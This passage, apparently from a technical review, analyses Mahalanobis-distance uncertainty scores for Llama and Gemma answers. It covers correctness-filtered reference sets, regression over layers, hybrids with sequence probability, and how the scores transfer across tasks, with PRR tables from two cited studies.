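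This version of RMD compares good answers to the task with all answers to something else, so its two reference sets differ in both subject and quality. Replacing the second set with rejected answers to the same task would give a more direct contrast, because RMD would then measure whether an answer looks more like the model's successes or its failures on that task. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report testing this, and it would require enough rejected answers to estimate a second covariance matrix.

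### Combining the layers

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so every answer ends up with 32 scores that tend to rise and fall together. Vazhentsev and colleagues compress them to ten principal components and train a linear regression to predict the negative of the quality metric. They call the result SATMD or SATRMD, depending on the distance; "MD regression" and "RMD regression" are plainer names. The training has four steps:

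1. Divide the calibration set into two parts.
2. Fit the Gaussians to the good answers in part one.
3. Score all the answers in part two, good and bad, and train the regression on those scores.
4. Refit the Gaussians to the good answers in the whole calibration set, and keep the regression as it is.

Vectors used in the fit score lower than new ones from the same distribution. Without the split, good answers would score lower than bad ones partly because the fit included the good ones, and the regression would learn to predict quality from this gap.

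The final refit uses more data but also changes the scale of the scores. Suppose part one of a short-answer dataset supplies 7,500 good tokens and the whole set supplies 15,000. By the sample-size formula, the refit then lowers the average MD of a new good token from about 9,000 to about 5,600. If every layer's scores shrink in proportion, the MD regression still ranks answers in the same order, but the density features lose weight relative to any other feature in the regression. The paper doesn't report results without the refit, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

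The regression also weakens the link between distance and novelty. It can give some layers or components a negative weight, in which case a larger distance there lowers the predicted risk of error. An average token-level MD still measures how far an answer lies from the good reference answers, while the MD regression predicts quality from distances.

Two further scores use sequence probability, the probability the model assigned to its whole answer. The combined score adds this probability to the regression as another feature. The rank-based hybrid uses the regression score to sort answers into familiar and unfamiliar. It ranks familiar answers by sequence probability alone, and for unfamiliar ones it takes a weighted average of their ranks on sequence probability and the regression score. The hybrid's cut-offs and weight are tuned on part two of the data, which was also used to train the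 regression. This may favour the regression score, but the effect should be small because the regression has so few coefficients.

### What the filter changes

A density fitted to unfiltered task data measures how closely an answer resembles the model's usual answers to such questions, whereas one fitted only to correct responses measures how closely it resembles answers the model got right. To see when this matters, suppose the hidden state has a single coordinate, with right answers centred at 0 and wrong ones at 4, each with variance 1.

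| Share of wrong answers | Unfiltered MD, right answers | Unfiltered MD, wrong answers | Filtered MD, right answers | Filtered MD, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.46 | 3.16 | 1 | 17 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 80% | 3.16 | 0.46 | 1 | 17 |

When the model is usually right, the unfiltered score already ranks wrong answers as more novel on average. When 50% of the answers are wrong, the score can't separate them from the right ones, and when 80% are wrong, it ranks the right answers as more novel. Keeping only correct responses in the reference should therefore help most on tasks the model does badly.

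But filtering helps only if wrong answers have a different centre from right ones. If both were centred at 0 and wrong answers were just more spread out, the unfiltered score would rank the answers in the same order as the filtered one. And if right and wrong answers had the same distribution, as Agnimo and colleagues suggest may happen with hallucinations, neither score could separate them.

The filter may also select for easy questions rather than for recognisable signs of a correct answer. An answer's hidden states depend on the question before it, so a reference set of correct answers also reflects which questions the model can answer. In the bank example, the invented 1987 fee might score as novel because the model fails most questions about old accounts. That would still be a useful warning at the bank, but the same signal might be useless on another task.

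### Filtered against unfiltered

The cleanest evidence for the filter comes from scores that use neither the regression nor sequence probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered token-level scores at each layer of Llama and Gemma on six datasets. The filtered scores did consistently better, with the largest gains in PRR (0.2 to 0.3) on MedQUAD, which contains medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The filtered fits used fewer tokens, so a larger sample can't explain the improvement.

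These gains are large compared with the scores. They would fit the example above if the models often failed on those two datasets, but the paper doesn't report what share of answers passed. Failed answers could also differ in format, for instance by being rambling or repetitive. Removing them would then improve the score without making it better at detecting fluent falsehoods.

The threshold for judging a response correct seemed to matter less. With Llama, Vazhentsev and colleagues tried AlignScore thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on the six datasets that used this filter. Results were generally stable except on MedQUAD, where 0.3 was clearly better. They reason that a lower threshold admits wrong answers and a higher one excludes right ones.

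On TruthfulQA, this stability is a little puzzling, because removing the filter hurt performance so much. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from discarding answers with an AlignScore close to zero, which even the lowest threshold does. But the threshold test used the combined score and the hybrid, and in both, sequence probability could hide a change in the density part. Repeating the test with the plain token-level scores would show which explanation is right.

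The sample-size test has a similar limitation. Training sets of 200 to 500 examples did nearly as well as sets of 2,000 to 5,000, except on SamSum and MedQUAD. The combined score and the hybrid beat sequence probability by a wide margin on MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU even with fewer than 200 examples.

This seems to need little data, but the paper describes the test as varying the data for the linear regression and doesn't say clearly whether the reference set shrank too. If it did, the covariance matrices for short answers can't have been invertible. MMLU answers had at most three tokens, so 200 of them give at most 600 vectors for Llama's 4,096 coordinates, even before the split and the filter remove any. The result would then depend on how the code handled matrices with no inverse.

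### Results on the model's own tasks

The table gives the PRRs on seven of the eleven datasets when calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. Quality means accuracy on GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Llama, MD regression | Llama, RMD regression | Llama, sequence probability | Gemma, MD regression | Gemma, RMD regression | Gemma, sequence probability |
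|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.062 | 0.181 | −0.128 | 0.048 | 0.239 | −0.139 |
| PubMedQA | 0.183 | 0.213 | −0.011 | 0.076 | 0.299 | −0.214 |
| MedQUAD | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.356 | −0.027 | 0.479 | −0.071 |
| SciQ | 0.385 | 0.542 | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.588 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.687 | 0.571 | 0.450 | 0.772 |
| GSM8k | 0.587 | 0.606 | 0.380 | 0.682 | 0.550 | 0.425 |
| MMLU | 0.623 | 0.504 | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.537 | 0.784 |

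The filtered reference was most useful on summaries, long medical answers and maths, where sequence probability was weak. On SciQ and TriviaQA, which have short factual answers, sequence probability alone did better than the RMD regression for both models. Adding sequence probability to the regression raised the PRR on TriviaQA from 0.394 to 0.702 for Llama and from 0.450 to 0.790 for Gemma.

In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tables, which cover eleven datasets, five of them with two quality metrics, the RMD regression beat the MD regression in 12 of 16 comparisons for Llama but only 8 of 16 for Gemma. RMD's improvement on MD in the regression scores was therefore less consistent than they say. The background fixed Gemma's poor result on MedQUAD but lowered its PRR on TriviaQA, GSM8k and MMLU by more than 0.1 each.

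Stronger support for using a background term comes from models that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that RMD had a higher AUROC than plain MD in every pairing of an open-weight model and a dataset. In one pairing, the AUROC was 0.859 with RMD and 0.386 with MD. This comparison tests the background term but not the correctness filter.

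The only model that the paper calls "Instruct", a Mistral model, appears in a fact-checking test for finding false claims within long answers. Its RMD regression had an AUROC of 0.647, slightly above the 0.620 for the probability of the claim's words. A method that checks whether the model's alternative words would change the claim's meaning reached 0.716, and a hybrid of that method and the RMD regression reached 0.750. The density score therefore improved detection for a chat model too, though its performance alone was modest.

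### What the reference set inherits from the quality metric

"Correct" here means that an answer passed an automatic test, so the test's mistakes carry over into the reference set. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran a small check of how well such tests match human preferences. One of the researchers compared pairs of model answers, 50 per dataset, without seeing the automatic grades. The table shows the share of pairs on which a metric agreed with the human preference minus the share on which it disagreed.

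| Dataset | Exact match | AlignScore | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| XSum | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

AlignScore agreed well with human preferences on short answers, but the token-level experiments used exact match there. They relied on AlignScore for XSum summaries, where it agreed much less well. With only 50 pairs, its true agreement on XSum could be anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.56.

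Exact match is probably a better filter than it looks here. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers that are worded differently, so it wastes data but lets few wrong answers through. However, this narrows the reference set, so correct answers in another form could score as novel.

Letting wrong answers through does more damage, because the MD of a group inside the reference set can rise by only a limited amount. With 100 independent tokens per answer and 4,096 coordinates, wrong answers of one kind can score higher by at most about two standard deviations of an answer's score if they make up 5% of the tokens that pass, and about 11 if they make up 1%. Real tokens are correlated, so the separation would be smaller in both cases.

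AlignScore also has several roles in the same experiments. On TruthfulQA, for instance, it was used to select the reference answers and grade the final ranking, and presumably as the regression's target. A score could do well there by picking up features that raise AlignScore but that a human reader wouldn't value. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference text, offers a partial check. On four of the five datasets with both metrics, Llama's RMD regression had a higher PRR under ROUGE-L than under AlignScore, so the score was not simply reproducing AlignScore. However, the regression may have had a different target for each metric, which would weaken the check.

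Stacey and colleagues show that two quality metrics can diverge widely on long answers. They trained a small neural network on Llama's hidden states to predict the quality of its PubMedQA answers. The PRR was 0.39 when they used AlignScore for both the training labels and the final grades, but −0.08 when they used a language model for the labels and AlignScore only for the grades. Changing the metric in a correctness filter could similarly change which long answers count as normal.

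### Leaving one task out

A chat model will meet tasks for which nobody has collected checked answers. To imitate this, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained their scores on 400 examples from each of the remaining datasets and tested them on the one they had left out. These are the PRRs for Llama, again with accuracy as the quality metric on MMLU and AlignScore on the rest:

| Dataset | Combined score, own task | Combined score, task left out | Hybrid, own task | Hybrid, task left out | Sequence probability |
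|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| MedQUAD | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.277 |
| SciQ | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 | 0.582 |
| MMLU | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0.405 |

The combined score fell on four of the five datasets and rose slightly on SciQ. The hybrid held up better, and Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest, based on its MMLU result, that it could generalise broadly. But on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the hybrid did almost exactly as well as sequence probability, which needs no reference set.

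On MMLU, the hybrid scored 0.770. If the density part had given every answer the same rank, the hybrid would have ordered the answers by sequence probability and scored about 0.405. The density part must therefore have carried useful information about multiple-choice answers, although none of the training data had that format. The hybrid also did better than when MMLU supplied its own calibration set, but that gain is hard to credit to a better reference set because too many other things changed.

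In the leave-one-out test, both the Gaussians and the regression's training examples came from other tasks. Layer weights that suit summaries may not suit medical questions, even with an ideal reference set. The regression's target also changed on some datasets. The leave-one-out test always used AlignScore, while the within-task target on MMLU was presumably accuracy. TruthfulQA's own calibration set has 408 examples, while ten other datasets would supply 4,000, so the fall from 0.353 to 0.122 can't come from having too few examples.

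The comparison is further complicated because the two scores use sequence probability differently. An answer of five tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a sequence probability of about 0.33. For 100 such tokens, it is about $2\times10^{-10}$. If the regression uses the raw probability, as the paper's formula implies, then training on a mixture of tasks mainly lets it learn to distinguish short answers from long ones. On a set of long answers, such as TruthfulQA, the raw probability is close to zero for nearly every answer. The hybrid uses ranks, which still distinguish between tiny probabilities. This could explain why the two scores diverged so much on TruthfulQA, regardless of any change in the reference set.

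Pooling the tasks also gives some of them much more influence than others. If TruthfulQA were left out and every answer ran to its maximum length and passed the filter, GSM8k would supply about 29% of the reference tokens, while the four datasets with short or multiple-choice answers would together supply about 7%. The filter shifts these shares towards the tasks the model more often answers correctly.

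An experiment could separate these causes by changing one part at a time. It could fit the Gaussians on other tasks while still training the regression on the target task, then do the reverse. A simpler experiment would drop the regression and sequence probability, and compare the plain token-level scores when the correct answers come from the same task and when they come from other tasks.

### Why right answers from another task may mislead

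There is a geometric reason to expect trouble when the reference answers come from another task. Let $a$ be the gap between the reference mean and the right answers on the new task, and let $b$ be the shift from right to wrong answers on that task. If right and wrong answers vary equally around their own means, the average MD of wrong answers exceeds that of right ones by

$$b^\top\Sigma^{-1}b+2a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b.$$

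On the original task, $a$ is about zero, so only the positive first term remains. Suppose the new task lies 10 standard deviations from the reference and wrong answers shift by 4. The first term is then 16, but the second can be anywhere from −80 to 80, depending on the angle between the two shifts. Wrong answers could easily lie closer to the reference set than right ones, which could make the PRR negative.

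Stacey and colleagues found signs of a mismatch of this kind in Llama's middle layer. They projected answers to TriviaQA questions onto the two directions that best predicted AlignScore in the training data. Right and wrong answers were partly separate when the training data came from TriviaQA, overlapped more when it came from a mixture of other datasets, and mostly merged when it came from different kinds of task. A linear probe trained on the target data could still predict quality, so the information was present in different directions.

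They also tested the regression scores and hybrids at several distances from the training data, always with 1,800 training examples. They describe the reference as a subset of those examples, and they compare complete methods rather than filtered and unfiltered references. The PRRs below are averages over SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA.

| Score | Llama, own task | Llama, task left out | Llama, different tasks only | Gemma, own task | Gemma, task left out | Gemma, different tasks only |
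|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD regression | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| RMD regression | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Combined score, RMD | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid, RMD | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When the training data included other question-answering datasets, the RMD hybrid did worse than sequence probability for both models, whereas in the original leave-one-out test it did about as well or better on all five datasets when AlignScore or accuracy was the quality measure. Only a hybrid based on plain MD did slightly better than sequence probability for Llama (0.59 against 0.57), and it did worse for Gemma. On datasets with long answers, leaving the task out of the training data lowered the RMD regression's PRR from 0.16 to 0.03 for Llama and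 from 0.20 to −0.15 for Gemma. Sequence probability also did poorly on these datasets, with PRRs of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma.

The two regression rows leave out sequence probability, which removes one complication from the original test, but the reference set and the regression's training data still change together. A related result suggests the reference set isn't the only cause of the drop. On Llama's short answers, the small neural network, which has no reference set, fell from 0.63 on its own task to 0.46 with the task left out and 0.35 with only different tasks.

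A reference from one similar task did no better than a broad one. For Llama, the MD and RMD regressions had PRRs of −0.15 and −0.11 when trained on a single other question-answering dataset, and both reached 0.21 when trained on several datasets from different kinds of task. Gemma's results showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the small differences are weak evidence.

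Stacey and colleagues then proposed an alternative hybrid that predicts quality with the neural network and uses MD only to decide how much to rely on that prediction. For an answer close to the training data, the network and sequence probability get about equal weight. For an answer farther out than half of the training examples, the hybrid uses only sequence probability. With the task left out, it reached 0.61 for both models on short answers, and on more distant data it matched sequence probability exactly. It did poorly on long answers, where sequence probability is a bad fallback. The reference set for this hybrid only has to represent the network's training data, which whoever builds the detector already has.
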